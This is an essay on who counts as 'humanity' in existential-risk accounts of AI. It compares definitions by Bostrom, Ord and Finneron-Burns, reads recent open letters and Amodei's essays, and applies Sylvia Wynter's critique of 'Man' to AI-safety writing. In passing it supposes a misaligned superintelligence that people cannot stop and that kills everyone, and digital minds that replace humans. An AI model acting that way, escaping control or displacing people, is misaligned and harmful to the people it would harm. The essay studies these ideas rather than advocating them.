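# Who counts as "humanity" in existential-risk accounts of AI

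## What existential-risk writers mean by "humanity"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning the value that people and their descendants could still bring about. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and the heads of several AI companies now say so too. The usual worry is that developers will build a system more capable than any human, fail to give it the goals they intended, and be unable to stop it. Writers who make this case tend to call those in danger "humanity", "we" or "everyone".

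Some critics argue that "humanity" in existential-risk writing has the features of one particular kind of person. They say the universal "we" presents all people as standing in the same relation to a danger, which hides who faces harm and whose idea of a good future the writers want to protect. These critics draw on Black studies, postcolonial theory and posthumanism. Scholars in Black studies examine the history and thought of people of African descent, and some study how slavery shaped the category of the human itself. Postcolonial theorists study how European empires ranked peoples and their knowledge, and how those rankings have outlived the empires. Posthumanists question whether the rational, autonomous human subject should be the measure of value. Posthumanism differs from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, but existential-risk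 writers use the word "posthuman" in the transhumanist sense.

How far the objection succeeds depends partly on what existential-risk writers mean by "humanity", and they have not all meant the same thing.

### The definitions

Most later writing starts from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks on a grid by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, which is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it. A terminal harm annihilates its targets or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. A lifetime in prison is terminal in this sense. Bostrom's examples fill five of the grid's six cells, and existential risk is the sixth, which covers harms that are both global and terminal.

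| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

In words, an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's grid of risks treats humanity as a population rather than as each of its members. He introduces intensity as how badly a danger would affect each individual in the group, but when he applies the idea he measures the effect on "the target population". The two measures give different results for any disaster that kills many people and leaves others to rebuild. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover.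 He adds that such events could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes genocide.

The definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom calls a sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some posthuman world arrives but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses the things "we value". AI could cause a bang if a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people) turned the solar system into a giant calculator. It could also cause a shriek if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, because the resulting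 world might reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". Bostrom's original list of existential disasters therefore included the possibility that a few people's values might take the place of everyone's. He concedes that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable.

Bostrom later enlarged the population and made its boundary more explicit. The widest scope in a 2008 version of the grid, discussed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), is "transgenerational", which covers everyone now alive and every generation that could come to exist. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom wrote that by "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species *Homo sapiens*, because the concept of a species does not mark out what people have reason to value. If humans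 evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with the people of today, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. The definition of existential risk from the same period, as quoted by the existential-risk research group Convergence Analysis, refers to the "premature" extinction of such life or the destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". Extinction after a long and full existence would therefore not count.

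In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. He distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and from an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, Ord explains that he speaks of humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and argument. If people "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his term "humanity" includes them.

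Bostrom's test of membership is intelligence, and Ord's is responsiveness to moral reasons. The choice between these tests makes no difference for most disasters, but it does for AI. Bostrom classifies a badly programmed superintelligence as a "bang", a disaster in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, but the machine that killed the humans is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. To count this as an existential catastrophe, he has to either deny that the machine is life or rely on the lost potential. Ord has less trouble, because a machine that no moral argument could move is not a moral agent, so its survival would not be humanity's survival.

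Who counts as humanity also depends on descent. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, that species would fit the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", but Bostrom wrote in 2009 that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis accordingly reads the definitions as being about humanity "or its descendants". It accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe could in theory be no great loss, if unrelated moral agents elsewhere did something good with the part of the universe that humans left empty.

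Writers in the field disagree even about the word "potential." In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The two give different answers for a civilization that could still flourish but almost certainly will not, because it has lost nearly all its expected value while keeping its potential.

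### What would have to survive

Bostrom and Ord do not equate humanity with the human species. *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, examines what that commits them to. She begins with the dictionary sense, in which humanity is all the human beings now alive and goes extinct when the last one dies. She then describes futures in which that sense seems to give the wrong answer about whether humanity has gone extinct.

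She calls one scenario Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves a few survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but are too few to rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she doubts that anyone who works to reduce existential risk would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived. In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, along with complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human being leads a wretched life because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

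If humanity has ended in these futures, the word must mean more than living bodies. The virus case suggests that it means human capacities and achievements. The philosopher Johann Frick uses the word this way when he locates what is special about humanity in its capacity for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and its sense of history. Hell on Earth suggests that "humanity" can also mean human flourishing. Finneron-Burns finds traces of that sense in Ord, who describes extinction as leaving a world bereft of human flourishing when he could have said bereft of humans.

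Finneron-Burns uses her last case to challenge these broader senses of "humanity". People upload their minds to machines, or an AI becomes conscious, and the machines go on making discoveries, feeling emotions and enjoying culture after the last *Homo sapiens* has died. If humanity consists only of capacities and flourishing, it survives in this case. Bostrom accepts this openly and Ord appears to. To Finneron-Burns, neither seems concerned about humans themselves, as opposed to what humans have done or could do. She cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that people ought to engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to artificial beings with better lives.

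She avoids that conclusion by adding the body back to her final definition of humanity, "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows a distinction between objective and subjective value from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Which species reasons and flourishes may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to human beings, who feel kinship with their own kind.

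The cases show that "humanity" can mean several distinct things, and that what counts as a disaster depends on which meaning a writer chooses. They give weaker support to her own definition. She reports what she suspects most people would think but offers no survey, and a reader who feels no special kinship with human bodies has little reason to include them in the definition. Her definition also has the uncomfortable result that, in Hell on Earth, billions of people could be alive and suffering although humanity no longer exists. She applies her conditions to the population as a whole and does not use them to exclude any person. Still, the critics distrust the sort of definition that makes reason and culture a requirement for belonging to humanity, and hers appears in a paper that sets out to defend human beings against their replacement.

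### Four futures compared

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see when they are applied to the same futures, as in the table. The entries for Bostrom and Ord show whether each future is an existential catastrophe, while those for Finneron-Burns show whether humanity has come to an end, which is the narrower question she asks.

| Future | Bostrom | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|
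| A plague kills 90% of people and civilization recovers | No | No | No |
| A contented world never develops further | Yes, a crunch | Yes, if the halt is irreversible | Probably not |
| A tiny remnant survives and cannot rebuild | Yes | Yes, an unrecoverable collapse | Yes |
| Digital descendants replace people and flourish | No | No, if they are moral agents | Yes |

The plague would kill more than seven billion people at today's population. It is terminal for each of them but endurable for humanity, because the survivors rebuild and the long-run future stays open. Bostrom says that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. The plague also falls outside the category of existential risk only because the example assumes that humanity recovers. Nobody could be sure of recovery from a real disaster on this scale, so it would carry some existential risk. Bostrom himself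 thinks a collapsed civilization might not recover, because its predecessors might have used up the most accessible resources.

In the contented world, nobody suffers. People are healthy and free, make music and raise children, but their technology never passes its present level. Bostrom counts this as a catastrophe whether a world government holds progress back, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*, or the next steps prove too hard. Ord's definition covers it only if people can never go further, because people who could but choose not to still have their potential. Even then, the case fits poorly with his three outcomes, none of which is pleasant to live in. Finneron-Burns would find bodies, reason, culture and flourishing all present, but she also gives some weight to continued progress, so her verdict is not certain. Of the four futures, this is the one whose classification depends most on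 what one thinks a good future contains.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that a future in which a small remnant population "ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe. Every sense of "humanity" except the dictionary one gives the same answer. The death toll would exceed that of the plague by at most a tenth of the population, but this case counts as an existential catastrophe because the survivors have no prospect of recovery.

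The accounts disagree about digital descendants, and the disagreement is over AI. Bostrom attaches a condition. If one selfish uploaded mind seized power and shaped the posthuman world to its own preferences, the result would be what he calls a "shriek." He also raises, but leaves open, the question of whether a desirable posthuman world would have to include as many as possible of the people now alive. Apart from that, his definition and Ord's depend on the outcome, and neither includes a condition about whether people consented to being replaced.

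### Four roles for "we"

A definition settles who belongs to humanity. It does not settle what part humanity plays in a given sentence, and sentences about AI risk use "we" in at least four parts:

- those who would die
- those who cause the danger
- those who decide what to do about it
- those whose future the speaker values

In the published version of a talk he gave in London in 2019, Ord says, "We have gained the power to destroy ourselves, and all our potential, forever". The "we" that gained the power is the cause of the danger, "ourselves" are the people who would die, and "our potential" belongs to the people whose future is valuable, most of whom do not exist yet. Later in the talk, he also gives humanity the role of deciding what happens, saying that "what we do with our future is up to us" and that humanity's future is almost entirely within its control. He describes humanity as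 short of patience, prudence and wisdom, as if it were one person.

Whether "we" includes everyone depends on the role it describes. If AI kills everyone, "we would die" is true of every reader. "We gained the power" is harder to apply to everyone, because Ord dates the new era of risk from the first atomic bomb, which one government built, and a small number of companies build the most capable AI systems today. Who decides depends on institutions and may change from year to year. Ord's valued future is "our potential", which includes Finneron-Burns, although she remarks that she is forty, can expect about forty-three more years, and is unlikely to contribute any of the achievements he has in mind. She adds that the good of humanity in this sense can conflict with the good of the people who make it up, for instance if avoiding extinction required present people to accept severe hardship.

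Ord answers at least part of this. He presents "the perspective of humanity" as a deliberate change of viewpoint, like moving from asking what a person should do to asking what a nation should do, and then asks what part each of us should play. Someone can adopt that viewpoint without believing that everyone shares the power or the blame equally. The risk is in switching between the roles given to "humanity" without notice, so that a conclusion about who should decide seems to include everyone only because a premise about who would die does.

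### The word in recent documents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The statement contains neither "humanity" nor "we". On its natural reading, those who would die are humanity in the dictionary sense, all living humans, and the other three roles are left unfilled.

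*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its title uses the same sense of humanity and distinguishes whoever causes the danger ("anyone") from those who die ("everyone"). An open letter published a month later called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that the signatories included scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders, and that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released polling in which the public generally agreed with them. The polling bears on the deciding role because it is an attempt to show that the demand has support beyond the signatories.

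The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from inside the AI industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request that the U.S. government help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and it does not contain the word "humanity". The "we" in "We request" refers to the signatories. A count he quotes puts those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 4% of the three companies' staff. The "our" in "Our ability to understand or control" AI systems is vaguer and could mean the developers or people in general. The signatories assign the decision to "industry, government, and society at large". They also write about realizing AI's potential, rather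 than humanity's potential as Bostrom and Ord do.

That phrase drew the sharpest criticism in Soares's reply, which thezvi also reprints. Soares wrote that AI has the potential to "wipe us out" and that the wording assumes the technology is a good thing that needs a little care. Several signatories used more universal language in their own comments than the letter did. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared a race in which "we will all lose together". His colleague Jason Wolfe said that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress.

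None of these documents plainly includes digital successors in "humanity." Another open letter, the "Pro-Human" letter, which a large bipartisan coalition signed, goes further and rules them out. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* summarizes it as a call to put humanity ahead of AI as incentives for automation and replacement grow. Its sense of the word is close to Finneron-Burns's and at odds with Bostrom's. An objection to Bostrom's definition of humanity therefore does not automatically apply to the public letters, which mostly seem to use the word for the people now alive.

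Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses more of the roles in his essays and moves between them more freely. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which would test "who we are as a species". He did not identify who would hand over this power, although he runs one of the companies building the technology. In September, Amodei (2026) was more definite about the cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first "we" in "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" can only refer to AI developers, as can the second. "Humanity" appears in that essay mainly as the beneficiary. Amodei writes that past technologies "uplifted and ennobled" it and that refusing to build AI would deprive it of good things.

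The September essay addresses who decides in a three-step plan. First, Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators. AI companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation, but the plan includes no separate step for society. Dave Karpf (2026) takes up this issue in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking who should do the pacing and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He also observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it proposes to slow.

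By November the roles were more distinct. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risks depend on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it", naming the cause and the deciders separately and identifying neither with humanity as a whole. In another passage, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he rejected a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This "we" excludes the governments of a large part of the world's population, whose citizens would die with everyone else if the essay's warnings came true. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, responded, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", by which he meant that the United States Congress must do so.

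## Black studies: Sylvia Wynter's argument that "Man" stands in for the human

Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist, playwright and theorist, argues that modern Western societies teach people to mistake one kind of person for the human being as such, and that people make this mistake even when they sincerely mean everyone. Writers on AI risk could fix most of their shifting uses of "we" by saying who builds AI, who would die and who should decide, but Wynter's argument suggests that clearer wording would not be enough. Critics of AI-risk writing have borrowed the central terms of the two works discussed here, although neither work is about AI risk.

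In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) calls the Western bourgeois model of the human being "Man". She argues that Man "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", so people who look after Man's well-being believe they are looking after the species. "Coloniality" in her title refers to the hierarchies of power, knowledge and human worth that colonial rule set up and which have outlasted it.

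### How Man replaced the Christian

Wynter starts from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea that minds and societies correct themselves to preserve a "descriptive statement" of what they are, much as a body keeps its temperature and blood chemistry steady. She uses "descriptive statement" to mean a society's governing account of what a human being is. What people learn from school, scholars and stories tends to keep this account in place, and those who grow up with it experience it as fact.

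In medieval Western Europe the account was Christian. Human beings were sinners by nature, and only the Church's sacraments could redeem them. The celibate clergy stood for the spirit and everyone else for the fallen flesh. Scholars saw the same division in nature. They thought the heavens were perfect and that God had condemned the Earth to stay motionless at the bottom of the universe, so the stillness of the ground seemed to be evidence of human sinfulness. They also believed that the tropics were too hot to live in and that the Western hemisphere lay under water, outside God's grace.

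Renaissance humanists, many of them laymen whom this scheme ranked below the clergy, offered a different account. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, the fifteenth-century Italian writer Pico della Mirandola retold the story of Adam without the Fall. God places Adam at the midpoint of creation and leaves him free to sink to the level of the beasts or to rise by reason towards the angels. Over time, the good human being came to be seen as a rational subject of the state who mastered his passions and obeyed its laws. Wynter credits this change with opening the way to modern astronomy, because the humanists' belief that God had made the universe for people's sake allowed Copernicus to argue that people must be able to understand it.

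She also thinks that rational Man needed a counterpart who lacked reason. Medieval Christians had defined themselves against heretics, infidels and pagans. Europeans now gave that role to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and to the Africans they enslaved. Wynter traces this change through a legal problem. Church doctrine let Christian rulers enslave Christ's enemies and take their lands, but no apostle had reached the Americas, so the people there could not have refused Christ. Spanish jurists first tried to solve this with the Requisition, a document that expeditions read aloud to give listeners a chance to refuse. The Cenú people reportedly answered that the Pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his.

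A stronger justification appealed to the nature of the people Spain was conquering. Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist and royal historian, wrote that Indigenous people were inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and "almost as monkeys are to men". The missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas disputed this in the 1550s. He denied that God would have made so much of the human family lacking reason, and wrote that even human sacrifice was an error that began in natural reason. According to Wynter, Sepúlveda's position won in practice, and a distinction between human and subhuman replaced the one between Christian and non-Christian.

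However, to spare the Indigenous people of the Caribbean, Las Casas proposed importing enslaved Africans. He repented when he learned how traders had captured them. The philosopher Benjamin Davis (2025), in *Another Humanity*, treats the episode as the classic example of a false humanism. Wynter's explanation is more charitable and more useful for her argument. In her account, Las Casas's theology told him to ask whether the slaves' owners had lawful title to them, and he believed at first that they did, so he could recommend slavery while sincerely believing in one human family.

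In Wynter's account, Man changed form in the nineteenth century, when biology replaced reason as the basis for defining the human. A human being became a natural organism that evolution had either selected or, in her word, "dysselected", and Europeans now ranked people of African descent lowest. Katherine McKittrick (2015), in *Sylvia Wynter*, includes a conversation with Wynter assembled from exchanges that began in 2007. "Unparalleled Catastrophe for Our Species?", as the conversation is titled, describes the economic side of Man more clearly. Its model person is *homo oeconomicus*, a breadwinner, taxpayer and investor who overcomes scarcity by accumulating wealth.

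Each account of the human, in Wynter's telling, includes a threat and a cure:

| Account | Good human being | Threat | Cure | Who falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | Faithful subject of the Church | Original sin | The sacraments | Heretics, infidels, pagans |
| Rational Man | Self-governing subject of the state | One's own passions | Obedience to the state's laws | Indigenous and African peoples |
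| Biological and economic Man | Breadwinner and investor | Natural scarcity | Economic growth | Black people above all, other colonized peoples, the jobless poor |

Overrepresentation means treating one row of this table as a description of humanity, and so seeing other ways of being human only as the lack of what Man has. Wynter thinks other peoples also took their own norm for the human norm. When Europeans arrived in the Congo, people there saw white skin as a monstrous deviation and classed the newcomers with dead ancestors. But Europeans placed outsiders only below the human, and their states went on to conquer much of the world.

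Wynter relies on specialists for the Spanish part of this history, above all the historian Anthony Pagden, who documented the crown's search for new legal grounds. She adds readings of *The Tempest* and of a play by Lope de Vega in which the dispossession of an "irrational" native ruler appears just. This is good evidence that some Europeans drew the line she describes and had a motive for drawing it. It is much weaker evidence that a single account of the human has governed Western thought for five centuries, which she puts forward as a proposal in an essay whose subtitle ends with the words "An Argument".

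### What Wynter takes from Fanon

Wynter's explanation of how people absorb such an account comes largely from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French colony of Martinique. Fanon described a colonial school curriculum that presented Africa and Black people in uniformly negative terms and included no Black voice in reply. Black pupils in Martinique learned to look down on Blackness, including their own. Wynter saw this as the normal result of an education built on Man.

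Biologists distinguish the evolution of a species (phylogeny) from the development of an individual organism (ontogeny). Fanon added sociogeny, the making of a person by society. On this view, what counts as human is partly a social product, which people maintain by teaching it and living by it. "Being human is a praxis", Wynter told McKittrick, meaning something people do.

Part of Wynter's argument is hard to dispute, since societies do teach their members different ideas of what a good man or woman is. She also makes a much more ambitious claim, that human beings are a hybrid of biology and storytelling, and that a society's founding stories direct behaviour through the brain's chemical system of reward and punishment. She acknowledges that "if the biocentrists are right, then everything I'm saying is wrong", where biocentrists are people who think humans are purely biological organisms.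 For the neurochemistry, her 2003 essay relies on a 1980 essay by the biologist James Danielli, which is slight support for a theory of all human societies. Critics of AI-risk writing need only the modest claim that people learn a standard of the human and can mistake it for a fact about everyone.

### The "we" of climate reports

Wynter's clearest discussion of a universal "we" concerns climate change. In her conversation with McKittrick, she discusses a 2007 *Time* article on a United Nations climate panel's findings. According to the article, human activities caused global warming, which began in about 1750 and sped up from about 1950. Wynter objects to the word "human". She says that the Masai of East Africa "have nothing to do with global warming" and that the people responsible are "the Western and mimetically Westernized middle classes", in which she includes herself.

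Wynter attributes the date 1950 to the end of empire, when newly independent countries accepted the advice of Western economists, and of their own Western-trained economists, that they were underdeveloped and should grow in the Western manner. The timing alone does not prove this, since the countries that had already industrialized also burned far more fuel after the Second World War. The article's phrase "human activities" also has a milder reading. Climate scientists use it to rule out causes such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, and it need not mean that every human being is to blame.

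Wynter is concerned with the policies that follow from this diagnosis. She recalls a 1968 lecture in which the philosopher Jacques Derrida asked, "But who, 'we'?", implying that French philosophers had taken their own "we" for that of humanity. If a climate report makes the same assumption, she argues, it will draw its remedies from economics, the discipline of *homo oeconomicus*, and prescribe more of the growth that caused the problem. Those remedies will then harm the poor, who have already begun to suffer most.

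Wynter still accepts that the whole species is in danger. The title of the conversation comes from a remark she attributes to Einstein that unless people change their thinking after the splitting of the atom, "we drift as a species toward an unparalleled catastrophe". In 2003 she had already written that overconsumption in rich countries and overpopulation in poor ones threatened the habitat of the human species. This is compatible with her argument about "Man" because she distinguishes the "we" in danger, which is the whole species, from the "we" who caused the danger, who are mostly the global middle classes. In her view, the middle classes should not be left to decide alone what a remedy is for. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can reason the same way about the companies that build it.

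### The argument applied to AI

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply Wynter directly to AI safety, the research field concerned with misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, propose that the field's scope works as a descriptive statement, because it decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They say that safety is out of reach while anti-Blackness continues, meaning the placing of Black people outside or at the bottom of the category of the human, and the practices that follow from it. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

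1. **Historical.** European thinkers and states defined the human by reason, and later by evolutionary and economic success, and ranked Indigenous and Black peoples below the line.
2. **Conceptual.** People who grow up with a society's account of the human tend to take it for the human as such.
3. **Historical.** That account still prevails in the institutions where writers on AI risk learned to think.
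4. **About present-day texts.** These writers describe humanity, and rank the dangers to it, in Man's terms.
5. **Conceptual.** A conclusion about the good of humanity that rests on a description of one kind of person may not hold for other people.
6. **Conclusion.** Measures that protect "humanity" in the sense used in this writing may fail to protect much of the human species.

The conclusion depends on what present-day texts contain. A given author could describe humanity in the image of a Western professional even if Wynter's history is entirely wrong, or avoid doing so even if it is right. The first three premises make the fourth more likely but do not establish it.

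Silva and Oduro quote two well-known figures for the fourth premise, then test their expectations against published research. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, said that the prospect of digital intelligence replacing people "is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

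Tegmark's reasoning is poor whatever one thinks of Wynter. Even the things people most value would stop mattering to them once they were extinct, so this is no reason to neglect surveillance while they are alive to suffer from it. Hinton's remark is easier to defend. He accepts that discrimination is a threat to humanity but calls extinction a worse one. Extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else, so someone who cared only about Black people could agree with him if the risk were large enough. Both men rank harms by how many people they would affect and whether anyone could recover. Neither quotation shows that race, or an attachment to Man, explains the ranking.

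The definitions in the previous section create a further difficulty for Wynter's argument. If a disaster killed the entire Western middle class but left everyone else able to rebuild, it would count as an endurable harm on Bostrom's grid, like the plague that spares a tenth of humanity. A definition that protected only Man would hardly give that result. Wynter's argument is stronger against the idea of potential, because a critic can fairly ask whose idea of a human life makes Bostrom's contented world a catastrophe.

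The argument also applies to much besides AI safety. Wynter directs it at economics and at much Western feminism. Silva and Oduro cite Birhane and colleagues, who in 2022 used it against AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination and other harms AI systems do to people and groups. They also cite Workman and Dancy, who in 2023 used it against the whole process of building AI. That breadth is to be expected if Wynter is right about the modern West, but an objection that holds against both AI safety and its main rival, AI ethics, gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Wynter's pattern of threat and cure is even less specific, since it fits smallpox and vaccination as well as it fits extinction and a splendid future.

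### Can the category be repaired?

Scholars who accept most of Wynter's history disagree about what to do with the word "human". Zakiyyah Iman Jackson, a literary scholar, thinks that making sure it covers everybody would miss part of the problem, which lies both in Western thinkers' exclusion of Black people from humanity and in the terms on which they admitted them. In her 2020 book *Becoming Human*, as Davis reports, she reads African, African American and Caribbean texts as challenges to the idea of the human in Western science and philosophy.

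Las Casas is again an example, though not one Jackson uses. He counted Indigenous people as human, as rational souls whom missionaries could convert. They gained a powerful defender, but he took being fully human to mean becoming Christian. Ord's test of responsiveness to moral reasons raises a similar question, because it would include a great many beings but only by a criterion that Ord chose.

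Afropessimists hold that no change of terms could work. In their view, modern society depends on violence against Black people, and "human" gets its meaning by contrast with the people society treats as socially dead. The historian Achille Mbembe, whom Davis quotes, describes their position as "a war that would be waged against the very concept of humanity". Frank Wilderson, who popularized the name Afropessimism, says the basic conflict is "between the living and the dead" rather than between workers and bosses or settlers and natives. The only redress he can imagine is the end of the world, which he wants "without being burdened by a vision of a new world".

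Spectre's *To Save the World* (2021), an essay replying to Wilderson, takes him literally and calls his project suicidal. But "the world" could also mean the social order that makes Black people socially dead. On either reading, an Afropessimist would expect little from a more careful definition of existential risk. Yet if every appeal to humanity must fail, Afropessimists have to explain why so many Black radicals made such appeals when facing a danger to everyone.

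The Spectre essay collects examples from the early nuclear age. Martin Luther King wrote of "weapons that can annihilate all humanity". In 1946 the singer and activist Paul Robeson said, "The only alternative to world freedom is world annihilation." But they did not think everyone stood in the same relation to the bomb. Also in 1946, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois warned that colonized peoples might never be free if atomic weapons could keep the existing powers in place. In 1945 the conservative Black journalist George Schuyler wrote that the bomb "puts Anglo-Saxons definitely on top". Robeson noted that the United States got its uranium from the Belgian Congo. These writers could specify whose mines and whose weapons were involved and still speak of a threat to all humanity.

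Defenders of a remade humanism build on this tradition. Aimé Césaire, the poet from Martinique who taught Fanon, wanted "a universal enriched by every particular". Du Bois wrote that "Humanity is one and its vast variety is its glory". The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant spoke of living "another humanity", from which Davis takes his title. The British scholar Paul Gilroy calls his version planetary humanism. He proposes imagining political and economic systems "in which 'race' makes no sense", but insists that racism does much to shape the present ones. Wynter belongs with this group. She subtitled her essay "Towards the Human, After Man" and wants people to redescribe the human from the standpoint of those left out of Man.

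Davis defends keeping the word on practical grounds. He says every concept people have inherited is "contaminated by histories of asymmetrical power", so rejecting contaminated concepts would leave people with none. He thinks people should judge a concept by what they can do with it. Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led group in Minnesota, appealed to "our collective humanity" in its campaign against an oil pipeline. Davis also saw an anti-abortion billboard in Minnesota that read "ALL HUMANS HAVE HUMAN RIGHTS". The same words can serve opposite causes, and he thinks the remedy is to contest their use.

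He admits that many scholars on his own side praise universal humanity but say nothing when a particular people's rights are in question. His main example is Palestine. He suspects that some of the hostility to "the human" is a response to this silence more than to any theory. He also admits that the political record does not settle the dispute. Afropessimists see the long history of appeals to Black people's humanity as a failed strategy, while humanists see it as one that movements still use.

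Davis's defence supports the public letters on AI better than it supports the philosophical definitions. A public letter is meant to get something done, and a broad "humanity" may help it gather signatures from people who agree on little else. A definition of existential risk is supposed to identify which outcomes would be catastrophes, and the fact that campaigners find it useful does not show that it identifies them correctly.

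### Does a concept's history fix its meaning?

The most serious objection to using Wynter against AI-risk writing is that words change meaning. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists no longer think atoms are indivisible. Sepúlveda may have used "human" to exclude people, but when Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone would die, they mean everyone. The objection applies equally to the charge that parts of AI safety descend from the eugenics movement. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for inferring a fault in an idea from a fault in its source.

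Wynter's own account of astronomy's history strengthens the objection. She argues that modern astronomy grew out of the same Renaissance humanism that produced the idea of rational Man, and that Copernicus relied on the belief that God had made the universe for people's sake. Yet she accepts that astronomers came to know the heavens as they are. A defender of Bostrom or Ord may reply that if astronomy could move beyond its origins, so could the concept of humanity.

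Wynter argues that medieval Europeans needed to believe that the Earth was motionless because this seemed to confirm the ranking of clergy over laity. Once the state had displaced the Church, rulers no longer needed that belief, and astronomers could correct it. She thinks the concept of the human has not been corrected in the same way because the present social order still depends on it. Her claim is therefore about what the concept does now as well as where it came from.

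This is the best reply available. One can add that if a society would teach its members that their idea of the human was universal whether or not it was, then feeling that one has included everyone is poor evidence of having done so. Writers on AI risk therefore have good reason to check whether they have included everyone, but not to assume that they have failed. Under this reply, the critic must also show, with evidence from today's texts and institutions, that the concept is still connected.

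Wynter's argument makes such evidence hard to interpret. She says that Western and Westernized intellectuals uphold the existing order "in however radically oppositional a manner" they write. Taken strictly, this would let a critic treat an author who ignores racism and an author who condemns it as equally good examples of writing that upholds Man, so no text could count against the theory. Silva and Oduro avoid this problem by stating in advance which results would count against their expectations.

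Wynter's argument concerns who "humanity" refers to and what would be good for them, not whether AI is likely to cause extinction. A machine able to kill everyone would be just as dangerous if the people who warned of it had a narrow idea of the human. Theory of this kind can show that an author who counts every living person as human may still have based their idea of a good human future on only some of them. But theory alone cannot establish that a particular author or field has a narrow idea of the human. To find out whether AI-risk writers take a harm more or less seriously depending on who suffers it, a critic would have to compare how they treat disasters that were alike in size and in the chance of recovery but fell on different people.

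## Postcolonial and Indigenous thought: whose world is said to be ending

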